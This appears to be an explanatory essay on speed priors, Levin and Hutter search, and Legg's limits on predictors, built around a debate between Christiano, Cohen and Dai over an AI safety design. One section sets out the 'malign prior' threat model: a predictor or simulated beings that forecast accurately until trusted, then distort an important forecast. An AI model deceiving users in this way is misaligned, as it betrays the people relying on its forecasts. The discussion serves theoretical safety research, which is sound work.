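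Christiano replied that a prior which penalises time would give this search almost no weight. One simple penalty counts each doubling of a program's total running time as one more bit of length. The search then adds up to about 1,000 bits for its description plus 1,000,010 for its time. Writing the table out takes a million bits for length and only 10 for the time of a single prediction, which is about 1,000 bits fewer in total. Brute force saves nothing because searching through every million-bit string takes about a million doublings of running time.

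The program that uses ten trillion steps of reasoning is penalized 11,000 bits for its length and 43 for its running time. Its total is almost 990,000 bits lower than that of either of the other two programs. Under this penalty, a short description of the table helps only if it comes with a way to find the table without doing most of the search.

Christiano later added that he had misunderstood a detail of Cohen's prior on which this part of the exchange depended. He was apparently referring to the first version of the design, in which Cohen penalized a model of the world for the steps it took in each episode, but not for the steps needed to write the model out beforehand. A search at that earlier stage was not penalized, so Cohen's short description kept nearly all its weight. Cohen conceded that this could have strange effects, since programs would do as much work as possible in advance,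 and he later changed the prior. He did not think that penalizing the earlier stage would alter his argument.

Cohen had also proposed a search that needs less computation because it stops at the first approximation that is good enough and uses some cleverer procedure than trying everything. Christiano asked what this procedure would be. He said a goal-directed reasoner that understood the task would work, and he challenged Cohen to name a procedure that no such reasoner could beat on both speed and length. Cohen had no particular algorithm in mind, but he expected one to exist because the powerful algorithms that have been useful to humanity seem to have short descriptions. He suggested heuristic search as an example.

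Chess offers some support to both. Alpha–beta pruning, the standard method for skipping lines of play that can't affect the choice of move, takes a few lines of code and pursues no aims outside the game. But the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 also needed detailed rules for judging a position. Those rules came from people with goals, a team of engineers and grandmasters who spent years on them, rather than from the short method.

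### One algorithm or a mixture of many

Cohen had pictured the aliens sampling from a speed prior, which means choosing a program at random according to the weights and passing on its forecast. Dai asked why they would do this, since somebody who wants the best expected result would run the single algorithm with the highest expected utility. He also thought that if the aliens merely sampled, some other program that put more reasoning into predicting the richer world would make better forecasts and take over their weight.

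Dai is right that sampling can't beat picking the best option. The expected utility of a random choice is the weighted average of the options' expected utilities, and an average is never higher than the largest number in it. If the table is right 99 times in 100 and the crude rival 97, choosing between them by coin toss is right 98 times in 100 on average.

Cohen replied that the aliens would not know which world was using the prior, so they might hedge by targeting several. He guessed that further effort on one world would have diminishing returns once they had a better than even chance of taking it over. Christiano agreed, and thought this might lead the aliens to target nearly every world. He still thought Dai's basic point was right. The speed prior does not reflect how much the aliens care about each world or how likely they think it is. They could do better by using their own beliefs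 to infer the physical laws and then designing forecasts to fit them, while allowing for the extra weight that faster forecasts receive. Cohen answered that these were all adjustments to the same weights, and that the order in which the aliens applied them made no difference.

Dai's argument doesn't apply to averaging, though. Suppose a predictor has two equally plausible algorithms, one of which is exactly right. One gives a 90 percent probability that the next bit is 1, and the other gives 10 percent. Relying on either one gives an average log loss of 1.74 bits, because the choice is wrong half the time and a wrong choice leads to a large loss. Averaging the two gives a probability of 50 percent and reduces the loss to 1 bit. A predictor scored by log loss therefore has good reason to keep several algorithms if it has the computing power to run them, and a budget of a million steps is enough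 to run a thousand algorithms as fast as the table.

Even somebody who runs a single algorithm needs a prior to choose it. Expected utility depends on probabilities, so the aliens must decide how likely various physical laws are before they can say which approximation will do best. A length bias can enter here, because the scientist can give short laws more weight and then reason from those laws to rank the fast approximations, however long the approximations are. Cohen's argument about endless lists applies to the weighting of laws, and Christiano's explains why the ranking of approximations need not depend on length at all.

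### When the reasoner has aims of its own

The program that derives the table by reasoning might be an agent that forecasts accurately as a means to some other goal. Cohen argued that "do science" has a shorter description than "do science, then betray the user", so a preference for short programs should favor the harmless one. Dai thought an agent's description might be even shorter, because many different goals would give it a reason to do science.

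Christiano first made this argument about the universal prior in 2016. A very short program can specify a simple universe in which life evolves. That universe's inhabitants might try to control the program's output, predict our world accurately until we trust them, and then distort a forecast that matters. Mark Xu's restatement, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, adds that the program must specify where to read its output, such as one cell of a grid.

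Cohen replied in 2021 that the inhabitants couldn't see this output, since nothing in their universe depends on it. They would have no evidence about which of their actions affected it, and interfering blindly would probably spoil the predictions. Christiano answered that they could signal through many likely channels at once. He also thought a conspicuous signal would take fewer bits to locate than one particular camera on Earth.

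In 2024 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked how such beings could work out what to send. The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody inside a program can calculate it or simulate someone using it. The beings could instead study users of a computable substitute, but a practical substitute would favour fast programs over slow ones, such as a simulation of a whole universe. One commenter objected that approximate reasoning may be enough, since an expert on a panel can sway a decision without simulating the other members. Nostalgebraist replied that these beings would be reasoning about a prior that contains them, where even a small error might change the result completely.

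This objection is weaker against the 11,000-bit program, which needs no universe around it and fits the budget. Whether such a program would have aims depends on whether a search without aims can be as short and as fast, which Cohen left open.

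## Penalising time and memory: the speed prior and its variants

The penalty of one bit for each doubling of running time comes from Leonid Levin, who scored an output *x* by the program that produces it with the smallest sum of length and logarithm of running time:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p}\,\{\,l(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)\,\}$$

Here *l*(*p*) is the length of program *p* and *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps it takes to produce *x*. For a single prediction, the world's 1,000-bit rule scores 1,040 and the table scores 1,000,010. The rule's trillion steps add only 40 to its score because a trillion is about 2^40.

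### Running every program at once

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this score into a prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He started from a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase *i*, every program of length *l* ≤ *i* bits gets 2^(*i*−*l*) steps. So in phase 3 the two one-bit programs get four steps each, the four two-bit programs get two each, and the eight three-bit programs get one each, which gives every length eight steps in total. Phase 4 restarts these programs and gives each one twice as many steps. A program finishes by phase *i* exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most *i*, so outputs appear in the order of Levin's score.

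FAST produces any output as quickly as the fastest program for it would on its own, apart from a constant factor. The factor doesn't grow with the output, but it doubles with each extra bit in the program. For a 1,000-bit program that can't be shortened, the factor is a number with about 300 digits.

The speed prior is a random version of the same procedure. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that takes *i* tosses, a universal machine may run for 2^*i* steps. Whenever the machine needs the next bit of its program, another toss supplies it and the remaining time is halved. The speed prior of a string *x* is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*.

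Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, worked out what weight this gives each program. Up to a constant factor, a program of *l* bits that takes *t* steps gets 2^(−2*l*)/*t*, so its length counts twice. A longer program finishes in a later phase, which is less likely to happen, and the coin is also less likely to spell it out. Schmidhuber's prior therefore has a stronger length bias than Solomonoff's. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant in which length counts only once:

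$$S(x)\;\approx\;\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\,l(p)}}{t(p,x)}\qquad\qquad S_{Kt}(x)\;=\;\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-l(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

### What the speed prior costs and what it can predict

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, because a program that has not yet printed *x* may still do so after any number of further steps, and its full weight would then count. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the phases after phase *k* add at most 2^(−*k*) in total, so a computer can stop after phase *k* with a known limit on the error. Ten phases take 18,434 steps and leave out less than a thousandth of the total probability.

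The variant spreads more of its weight over long programs. By the bound that Filan and colleagues prove, it needs about 1,000 phases to leave out as little weight, and the number of steps in those phases has 305 digits. Schmidhuber's prior is easier to compute because it favours short programs more strongly. For a string of *n* bits, the time needed for a good approximation grows at most exponentially with *n* under his prior and at most doubly exponentially under the variant.

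If the data come from a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a computer can approximate Schmidhuber's prior in polynomial time too. But the bound on the work includes a factor of 2^(2*l*), where *l* is the length of the rule in bits, and for a 1,000-bit rule that factor has 603 digits. Filan and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time method approximates either prior on every string. So although these priors give slow programs less weight, a predictor limited to a million steps could not calculate them.

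In theory, both priors predict well. On a deterministic sequence that some program computes in polynomial time, their errors grow only like log *n*. If the world involves chance, and a program can estimate its probabilities in polynomial time, the variant's extra loss compared with someone who knows the true probabilities grows at most like √(*n* log *n*), so the average extra loss per observation shrinks to zero. Filan and colleagues could not prove this for Schmidhuber's prior, because reproducing random data exactly takes a long program and his prior penalises that length twice.

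For the trillion-step rule, the variant loses at most 1,060 bits over the first million observations and 1,070 over the first billion, compared with at most 1,000 under Solomonoff's prior. Taking a trillion steps for every prediction therefore raises this limit only slightly.

### Why slow, short programs still win

Suppose two programs produce the same output. One is 1,000 bits long and takes 2^60 steps, or about 37 years on a computer that runs a billion steps a second. The other is 1,500 bits long and takes 2^20 steps, or about a millisecond. Levin's measure gives the slow program 1,060 and the fast one 1,520, so it favours the slow one by 460 bits. Schmidhuber's prior favours it by 960 bits.

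The logarithm makes the penalty for running time very small. To make up for 500 extra bits under Levin's measure, a program has to be 2^500 times faster. Schmidhuber proved that as the output grows, programs that fall behind the fastest one by an ever larger factor lose all their influence, but this can take a very long time. If one program needs *n*² steps to print *n* bits, and another that is 500 bits longer needs only *n*, the two have equal weight when *n* reaches 2^500, a number with 151 digits.

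A hard limit of 2^30 steps, about a billion, excludes the slow program. A graded penalty can have nearly the same effect if it applies to every step instead of every doubling of the running time. For example, it could multiply a program's weight by β = 1 − 2^(−30) for each step, which is a penalty of about 1.3 billionths of a bit. The total penalty is then almost nothing for the fast program's million steps, but 1.5 billion bits for the slow program's 2^60 steps.

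| Rule | 1,000 bits, 2^60 steps | 1,500 bits, 2^20 steps | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's measure | 1,060 | 1,520 | short and slow |
| Schmidhuber's prior | 2,060 | 3,020 | short and slow |
| Hard budget of 2^30 steps | excluded | 1,500 | long and fast |
| β per step, β = 1 − 2^(−30) | about 1.5 billion | 1,500 | long and fast |

The two rules that favour the fast program are not equivalent. Under the per-step penalty, the 1,000-bit program would still win if it took 300 billion steps, far more than the hard budget allows. But among programs that run well within the budget, both rules still select mainly by length. The penalty never exceeds 1.5 bits for programs that take less than a billion steps. Similarly, a budget of a million steps per prediction does not narrow the 999,000-bit gap between the table and the crude predictor.

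A predictor also cannot judge programs by speed alone. For any data seen so far, one of the fastest programs just prints a stored copy of the data, and such a program can print anything afterwards.

### What Cohen's penalty was for

Cohen could not use the speed prior unchanged because its penalty depends on total running time, so the weight of any program falls towards zero as the data grow without limit. The loss bounds show that a predictor that averages over programs can tolerate this. But Cohen's system acts on its single most probable model, and as far as he could tell, it needed the true model to keep a positive weight. In the version he posted in 2019, he therefore penalised each model only once, at a rate of β per step, for the number of steps it could use in one episode.

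When β is tiny, the most probable model outputs coin flips, because any real prediction would take too many steps. If β is one half, each step carries a one-bit penalty. If each prediction is also treated as an episode, the trillion-step rule starts about a trillion bits behind the fifty-fifty program. It gains one bit per observation, so at one observation a second it needs nearly 32,000 years to catch up.

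Dai noticed, though, that the penalty stays fixed while the advantage of being accurate accumulates, so with enough data the more accurate program overtakes the less accurate one at any positive β. If β is 1 − 10^(−6), the rule incurs a penalty of about 1.44 million bits for its trillion steps, and the table incurs almost none beyond its million bits of length. The rule starts 444,000 bits behind the table and overtakes it after 5.5 million observations, or 64 days. A predictor limited to a million steps still can't run the rule, however much data it has.

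Dai doubted that a small β could make Cohen's system safe, since the same series of ever more accurate models would still appear, only later. Cohen replied that the penalty only had to outweigh differences in length between equally accurate models, not differences in accuracy, so that a harmless model would beat a slower, treacherous one with a shorter description.

That requires a fairly strong penalty, which Dai saw as a problem if an ordinary computer needs exponentially many steps to simulate quantum physics. An accurate model of our world would then be extremely slow, and β would have to be very close to 1 for that model to outweigh its rivals within a reasonable time. But with β that close to 1, speed hardly separates the faster models, and "everything comes down to program length." With β at 1 − 10^(−12), for example, the trillion-step rule is penalised by only 1.4 bits, and the penalties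 for a program that takes a thousand steps and one that takes a million differ by about a millionth of a bit.

By the end of May 2019, Cohen had also replaced program length in the prior with the model's number of states, which is roughly the size of the machine's table of instructions. He did this to stop models from doing unlimited work in advance. He had earlier been wary of this measure because some universal machines have very few states. If such a machine reads its program from random bits, it amounts to a mixture of all the models, and the system is supposed to choose just one.

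In the version published in 2020, Cohen and colleagues penalise memory instead of time. A model that can use ℓ cells of memory during an episode gets a weight proportional to β^ℓ. It can use unlimited memory between episodes. The room stays sealed during an episode, so an accurate model can stop simulating the outside world until the door opens. A model in which the system could earn reward by changing the outside world would have to simulate the room and the outside world at once, which Cohen and colleagues assume takes more memory. They prove that the system eventually uses only models that need no more memory than a perfectly accurate one, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) keeps this penalty.

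The evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. Cohen and colleagues looked at learning programs that scored above the median on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a set of test environments, and found that programs for larger environments used more memory. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't test the comparison between frozen and unfrozen worlds.

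Penalising memory disadvantages slow programs much less than penalising steps. A machine with 60 binary cells can count through 2^60 steps. If β is one half, the penalty for those cells is 60 bits, the same as Levin's measure gives for 2^60 steps.

The published rule also does not specify how a model's weight depends on its program. The weight must depend on the program in some way, and the proofs require the prior to have finite entropy, meaning that the sum of *w* log(1/*w*) over all the weights is finite. A prior that gave the most weight to the table of shortcuts could meet this requirement. The design that started the argument between Dai and Cohen therefore has to favour some programs, as Cohen said, but they need not be the short ones.

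### A belief about the world, or thrift?

Schmidhuber meant his penalty as a claim about what the world is probably like, whereas Cohen used his as a safety device. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), Schmidhuber complained that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He instead postulated that the total prior probability of everything that takes more than *t* steps to compute, by the most efficient method, should be inversely proportional to *t*. Doubling *t* therefore halves that probability.

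To defend the postulate, he imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes with limited resources. This programmer would sensibly use FAST and would be less likely to reach each later phase of it, so the inhabitants of a universe should expect theirs to be one that appears early. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he compares this to the data on your own computer, most of which took microseconds to compute, while a few files took hours and very few took days.

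The comparison only weakly supports a belief about physics. Files are quick to compute because people pay for computing time and choose their programs accordingly, but nobody knows whether anything similar limited how the universe was made.

The belief has testable consequences. Schmidhuber predicts that the apparently random timing of radioactive beta decay comes from a fast pseudo-random generator, and that large-scale quantum computing will not work well. He also gives the universe a probability of at most 2^(−*n*) of lasting 2^*n* times as long as it has so far, provided its early states were not unusually hard to compute. A large quantum computer that worked well would be evidence against the belief. Failure to find the generator would be weaker evidence, since he admits there is no known limit on how long the search might take.

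Anyone who believes that worlds that require a lot of computation are improbable has to specify which machine does the computing, because moving a program to another universal machine can slow it down by much more than a constant factor. Cohen thought that an ordinary computer might need 10,000 steps to do what a quantum computer does in 100, while Dai feared an exponential slowdown. On Cohen's figures, the time part of Levin's score rises from about 7 bits to 13. If the slowdown turned 100 steps into 2^100, it would rise to 100 bits.

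In Dai's question, a prior against worlds with more computing power no longer helps the predictor, because it already knows that it lives alongside one. It still has reason to save computation, but this should affect which program it runs, not which rule it believes the world follows. The engineer can be certain that the trillion-step rule is true and still use the table. A prior that penalised the rule for its slowness could stop her from running it only by making her doubt it. She does better to weigh the possible rules by how likely they are and consider her computing limits separately, when she chooses what to run.

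Levin's measure does exactly describe one kind of computing effort, the time needed to find something by blind search. FAST needs about 2^*Kt* steps to reach an output, so the score is the logarithm of that search time. One more bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and doubling the running time doubles the time spent on each, so the measure treats the two as equal. If the engineer derives the table by reasoning, she never makes that search, and the table's million bits require only the time to write them down and the space to store them.

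## Searching proofs for the fastest algorithm of any length

A computer can imitate the engineer by searching for proofs about programs instead of running the programs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a procedure that does this. It solves any precisely specified problem nearly as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it, however long that program is. This is the closest theory has come to Dai's suggestion of looking for the best algorithm regardless of length.

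Hutter was improving on Levin search, which divides its time among programs as FAST does and checks every output. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, shows that if some program of *l* bits solves the problem, Levin search takes less than 2^(*l*+1) times as long as running that program and checking its output. For a 100-bit program the factor is about 2.5 × 10^30, and it applies again to every new input. Levin search also needs a quick way to check answers, such as multiplying the proposed factors of a large number. Forecasts can't be checked quickly, because one has to run the world's rule or wait for the next bit.

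### How the procedure works

The procedure starts from a program that gives the right answers, however slowly. It spends 10 percent of its time going through all possible proofs in a formal system of logic, starting with the shortest. When a valid proof proves that a program *p* gives the same answer as the original on every input *x* and never takes more than *t*ₚ(*x*) steps, the procedure adds *p* and its time bound to a list.

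Another 10 percent of the time goes to calculating these bounds for the current input and noting which program has the lowest. The remaining 80 percent goes to running that program for one step, then two, four, eight and so on. Before each run, the procedure switches to whichever program now has the lowest bound. It stops when a run produces an answer.

Hutter proves that for every program *p* with such a proof, the total time on input *x* is at most

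$$5\,t_p(x)\;+\;d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)\;+\;c_p$$

The middle term is the time needed to calculate the bound, multiplied by a constant. The last term is the time spent finding the proof. Neither that constant nor the last term depends on the input, so the first term usually dominates on hard enough inputs. The 5 comes from the doubling. The last run is at most twice as long as the bound, and all the runs together are less than twice as long as the last one, so they take less than four times the bound. Running programs gets only 80 percent of the total time, which raises the factor from four to five.

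Hutter's example is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices. The school method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and a cleverer one takes a multiple of *n*^2.81. Nobody knew whether any method needed only a multiple of *n*² log *n*. If one exists, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's procedure already runs within a factor of five of it on large enough matrices.

The procedure chooses a program by its time bound, regardless of length. If the list contains a 1,000-bit program with a bound of a million steps and a million-bit program with a bound of a thousand steps, the procedure runs the million-bit program.

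### Where length comes back

The procedure has to find the proofs first, and the constants show what that costs. If the proof is *L* bits long and *l*(·) stands for length in bits, then

$$c_p = 40\cdot 2^{L+1}\cdot O(L^2),\qquad d_p = 40\cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)}$$

There are almost 2^(*L*+1) strings of up to *L* bits, and checking whether one of them is a valid proof takes about *L*² steps. Suppose two programs compute the same function. One takes a million steps per input and has a 100-bit proof, while the other takes a thousand steps and has a 1,000-bit proof. If we count exactly *L*² steps for each check, the step counts are as follows.

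| Length of proof | Constant *c*ₚ, in steps | Time at 10^18 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 10^36 | 32 billion years |
| 1,000 bits | 10^309 | 10^283 years |

Even the shorter search takes more than twice the age of the universe, and 100 bits is only about a dozen typed characters. The procedure can keep its place in the list of proofs between inputs, so it needs to do the search only once. But the faster program saves only 999,000 steps per input, so it would take about 10^303 inputs to save as many steps as were spent finding its proof. Until then, the procedure does better with the program that has the short proof, even though it officially ignores length.

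A long program can't have a short proof if the proof's last line must contain the whole program. A proof about a million-bit program is then more than a million bits long, and finding it takes as much computation as a brute-force search through all million-bit tables. The last line could instead contain a short program that builds the long one, such as a 5,000-bit finding procedure. That reduces the number of candidates to around 2^5,000, but only because the finding procedure is short.

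Chedid proposes a variant that appears to avoid the exponential constant, multiplying the running time by only about *L*². But the derivation assumes that the search ends before the time limit exceeds the fast program's own running time. The variant can't finish writing out an *L*-bit proof until its limit has passed 2^*L*, so the exponential constant remains.

Hutter also proves that a single program can be both nearly the fastest and nearly the shortest. This program wraps the search procedure around the shortest program that provably computes the function. The wrapper adds a fixed number of bits, and the result satisfies the same kind of time bound. Looking for longer programs therefore saves "at most a finite number of computation steps", but that number can have 300,000 digits. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider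 2^500 finite", and suggests that both Levin's search and Hutter's may be seen as academic exercises.

Searching for programs that write proofs can take much less computation than searching for the proofs themselves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is useful. It looks for these proofs by testing short programs that write them. Suppose a 60-bit program can write out the 1,000-bit proof in a million steps. This search finds the proof within 2^81 steps, or four weeks on the computer in the table above. The number of steps now grows exponentially with the length of the proof-writing program, so the search can feasibly find a long proof if it has a short description.

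### Problems with no fastest algorithm

Hutter considers only programs that have proofs because otherwise there may be no fastest program. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that for some computable functions, any program that computes the function can be replaced by one that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the replacement, so the sequence of faster programs never ends. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) gives a version in which each program's running time is roughly the logarithm of the previous one's.

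These ever faster programs also get longer, and no computer can generate the whole series. For such functions, Dai would be right that longer algorithms can keep getting better, but there is no general method for finding the next one. Hutter's procedure avoids this problem by ignoring every improvement that lacks a proof.

Blum's functions are artificial. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports that researchers widely believe no natural problem behaves this way. The theorem also matters little to a predictor with a fixed amount of computation, because it allows finitely many exceptions and a predictor makes only finitely many forecasts.

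### Asking for an approximation

Hutter's procedure accepts only exact equivalents of a rule, which is a more serious limit for a predictor with little computing power. The table of shortcuts is wrong once in 100 predictions, so the procedure never adds it to the list. If the trillion-step rule has no exact shortcut, the procedure can only run the rule itself, which takes more computing power than the predictor has.

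The predictor can solve this by no longer requiring a program equivalent to the rule. It can specify one that takes at most a thousand steps per bit and matches the rule on at least 98 percent of the next billion bits. The table meets this specification. The procedure can then keep searching proofs and switch whenever it finds a program with a higher guaranteed accuracy. Hutter allows for such specifications, since he says his theorem covers approximate methods that guarantee a given precision within a known time. He says it doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems.

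In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) similarly fixes the extra information systems may receive and compares the performance they can reach with each amount of work. He notes that producing a result with less work can require a much longer description, as with the rule and the table.

But a proof of 98 percent accuracy may be much harder to find than a proof of equivalence. Checking a billion bits by running the rule takes 10^21 steps, so a proof that wrote out the whole calculation would be at least that long. A proof short enough to find has to use some regularity in the rule, and Christiano's argument also assumed such a regularity. Hutter's procedure requires a proof, but the engineer can trust a table she derived by plausible but unproved steps and then watch how well it predicts.

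Hutter had already designed AIXI*tl*, an agent that chooses by quality among programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per action. It is a limited version of AIXI, his uncomputable ideal agent, which uses the universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Such an agent is a predictor if its actions are forecasts and its rewards are the forecasts' scores.

In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come. Before acting, the agent goes through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. It leaves out good programs that have no short enough proof. At every step, it runs all the programs it kept and takes the action with the highest estimate.

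Short programs have no advantage over long ones within the limit of *l* bits, but the agent has to run up to about 2^*l* programs for *t* steps each. If it can run a million steps per prediction and *t* is a thousand, *l* can be only about nine bits. To include the table, *l* would have to be a million. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, expected that removing the factor of 2^*l* without losing generality would be very difficult.

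AIXI*tl* also retains a length bias in how it defines expected reward. A program must not overestimate this reward, which is an average over possible worlds, weighted by the universal prior. Much like Christiano's scientist, AIXI*tl* therefore prefers short descriptions of the world but not short programs for acting in it.

### Searching in a better order

Schmidhuber separates the search method from the preference for short programs by letting his searchers start with any probability distribution over programs. He calls a searcher bias-optimal if it gives no program more time than that program's probability multiplied by the total search time. If a program has probability *P* and takes *t* steps to run and test, such a searcher finds it within *t*/*P* steps.

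Testing the table on 1,000 observations takes a million steps. The search finds the table within two million steps if the engineer gives it a probability of one half, but may take 2^1,000,000 times a million steps if she weights programs by length. Each search is optimal for the probabilities it starts with, so the guarantee holds whether she favors short programs or orders them by reasoning.

A search can use solutions to earlier problems to assign better probabilities to programs. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver stores each successful program and spends half of its time on new programs that begin with the latest one. In his experiment, it took about a third of a day on a personal computer to find a program that writes any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. Within a few more days it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes more than a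 billion moves with 30 disks. Reusing the earlier program made the search 1,000 times faster, the same speedup as shortening the solution by ten bits.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove a general version of this for problems whose answers can be checked. If past data share *n* bits of information with the solution, they can speed up finding it by a factor of up to 2^*n*. Past problems that share 900 bits with a 1,000-bit solution could therefore make it about as easy to find as a 100-bit one.

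By contrast, Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves a limit on searches that learn about a candidate program only from its score, which is how much of the data it reproduces. Under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge built into such a search can at most halve the number of candidates left to try. The engineer could then find a long program quickly only if she had already built in knowledge equal to most of the program's length in bits.

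Reasoning can avoid this limit because it uses information other than scores. Silva constructs a family of programs with *k* hidden yes-or-no choices, in which every wrong combination scores zero. With 40 choices, a search that uses only scores needs about 550 billion tries on average. Someone who looks at the first number in the output can work out all 40 choices with a few arithmetic operations for each.

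That shortcut works because the output reveals the choices directly. Silva shows that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no fast method can do this in general. For each fast method, there is a family of sequences that all have short and fast programs, but the method fails to find such programs for almost all of the sequences.

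## Sequences that defeat short predictors, and sequences that defeat every affordable one

A predictor doesn't have to find the program behind the data, so Silva's limits on finding programs don't settle how well it can forecast. Other results limit prediction itself. Hilary Putnam and Shane Legg showed that every computable predictor fails on some sequence only slightly more complicated than the predictor. Cryptographers study sequences that, if their assumptions hold, no predictor of any length can forecast better than by guessing in a feasible amount of computing time.

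### A sequence that contradicts its predictor

Take a predictor that always expects whichever bit has come up more often so far, or 0 if there is a tie. Build a sequence by running this predictor at each step and writing down the opposite bit.

| Step | 0s so far | 1s so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
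| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence alternates forever, and the majority vote is wrong every time, even though the pattern is simple. A predictor that always outputs the opposite of the last bit would get it right. But the same construction defeats that predictor by producing an endless run of identical bits, which the majority vote predicts well.

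Putnam used this kind of construction in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal method of inductive reasoning. As Sterkenburg presents the argument, Putnam required that such a method eventually pick up every pattern a program can generate and that a program be able to carry it out, but no method can meet both conditions. If the method gives probabilities, the construction always chooses a next bit to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. The method then loses at least one bit per step, while the program that generates the sequence could have predicted it with no loss. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this only because no program can compute its predictions, so no program can use them to construct such a sequence.

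### How long a powerful predictor must be

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) worked out how complex the contradicting sequence has to be. A predictor in this paper outputs a single guess, 0 or 1, and has unlimited time and data. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

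A program for the contradicting sequence needs a copy of the predictor and a fixed number of extra bits, *c*, with instructions to run it and flip the answer. If the predictor is *L* bits long, the sequence therefore has a complexity of at most *L* + *c*. Now suppose the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It never learns the contradicting sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*. Then

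$$n \;<\; L+c,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad L \;>\; n-c$$

If *c* is 100 bits, a 1,000-bit predictor fails at every step on some sequence of complexity at most 1,100 bits. A predictor that learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must be longer than 999,900 bits.

A predictor not much longer than *n* bits can eventually predict every infinite sequence that a program of up to *n* bits can print. Legg's construction runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel. Some stop printing and others print forever, and no general method can tell which will print forever, so Legg writes the number *h* of those that do into the predictor. After *k* observations, the predictor waits until *h* programs have each printed *k* + 1 bits, then predicts the next bit from the first of them whose output matches the data. Once *k* is large enough, only the programs that print forever get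 that far, and the data have ruled out all those whose output differs from the sequence.

The number *h* is less than 2^(*n*+1), so it takes *n* + 1 bits to write down, plus about 2 log₂(*n* + 1) bits to mark where it ends. Apart from a constant for the instructions, the predictor is therefore 1,021 bits long when *n* is 1,000, and 1,000,041 bits long when *n* is a million. Nearly all of that length is *h*. A much shorter program could not compute *h*, because it would give a predictor shorter than the lower bound allows.

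The lower bound still holds when time and memory are limited. A program can produce each bit of the contradicting sequence by running the predictor once and flipping the result, which takes almost no extra computation. If the predictor takes a million steps per prediction, the sequence takes a few more than a million steps per bit. Legg's proof works for any measure of complexity under which flipping one bit adds little complexity. A world therefore needs hardly any more computing power than a predictor to defeat it.

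A predictor can be short, though, if it has far more computing time than the world. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose first *n* bits take fewer than 2^*n* steps to generate, for all large enough *n*. After *n* observations, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and predicts the next bit from the first one that matches the data. It would even learn the trillion-step rule, since a trillion steps per bit soon totals less than 2^*n*. But the rule is 1,000 bits long, so the predictor first tries it after 1,000 observations, when each prediction takes about 2^2,002 steps. With a limit of a million steps, it could not finish its prediction after nine observations.

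### Predictors whose power nobody can prove

Legg also shows that very powerful predictors cannot be certified. Suppose a program searches all the proofs in some formal system for one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million. When it finds such a proof, it prints the predictor and stops. The program needs only the rules of the system, the search instructions and the number one million, so a few thousand bits may be enough.

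If the search succeeded, those few thousand bits would completely describe the predictor it printed. But the lower bound is about a million bits, so the search can never succeed in a system that proves only true statements. The same argument works for every *n* above some limit, which Legg puts at around 1,000 for reasonable formal systems and machines. The construction with *h* shows that predictors with this power exist, but nobody can prove that any given program is one of them. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

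The limit applies to proofs about every sequence up to a certain complexity. A proof of how well the table matches the trillion-step rule is about a single sequence, so a search like Hutter's might still find such a proof.

### How much the theorem supports long algorithms

Legg's theorem is a reason not to rely on short predictors in a world that may be complex. Someone who considers only predictors of up to 1,000 bits will miss some patterns of about that complexity, however much data and time she has. Dai can fairly cite the theorem against a strict limit on predictor length.

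The theorem, however, concerns the worst case, a sequence built from the predictor's own code. A human opponent might have a copy of that code, but few natural processes contain one. Legg partly answers this objection by constructing, for every *n*, one sequence of complexity only slightly above *n* that no predictor shorter than *n* can learn. Each term of the sequence differs from the prediction of whichever short predictor has made the fewest mistakes so far. Since there are only finitely many short predictors, each of them goes on making mistakes forever.

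Those mistakes could be so rare that no user would mind them. Up to 2^*n* predictors may take turns in the lead, so when *n* is 1,000, the proof doesn't guarantee that each has made even one mistake until about 2^1,000 steps have passed.

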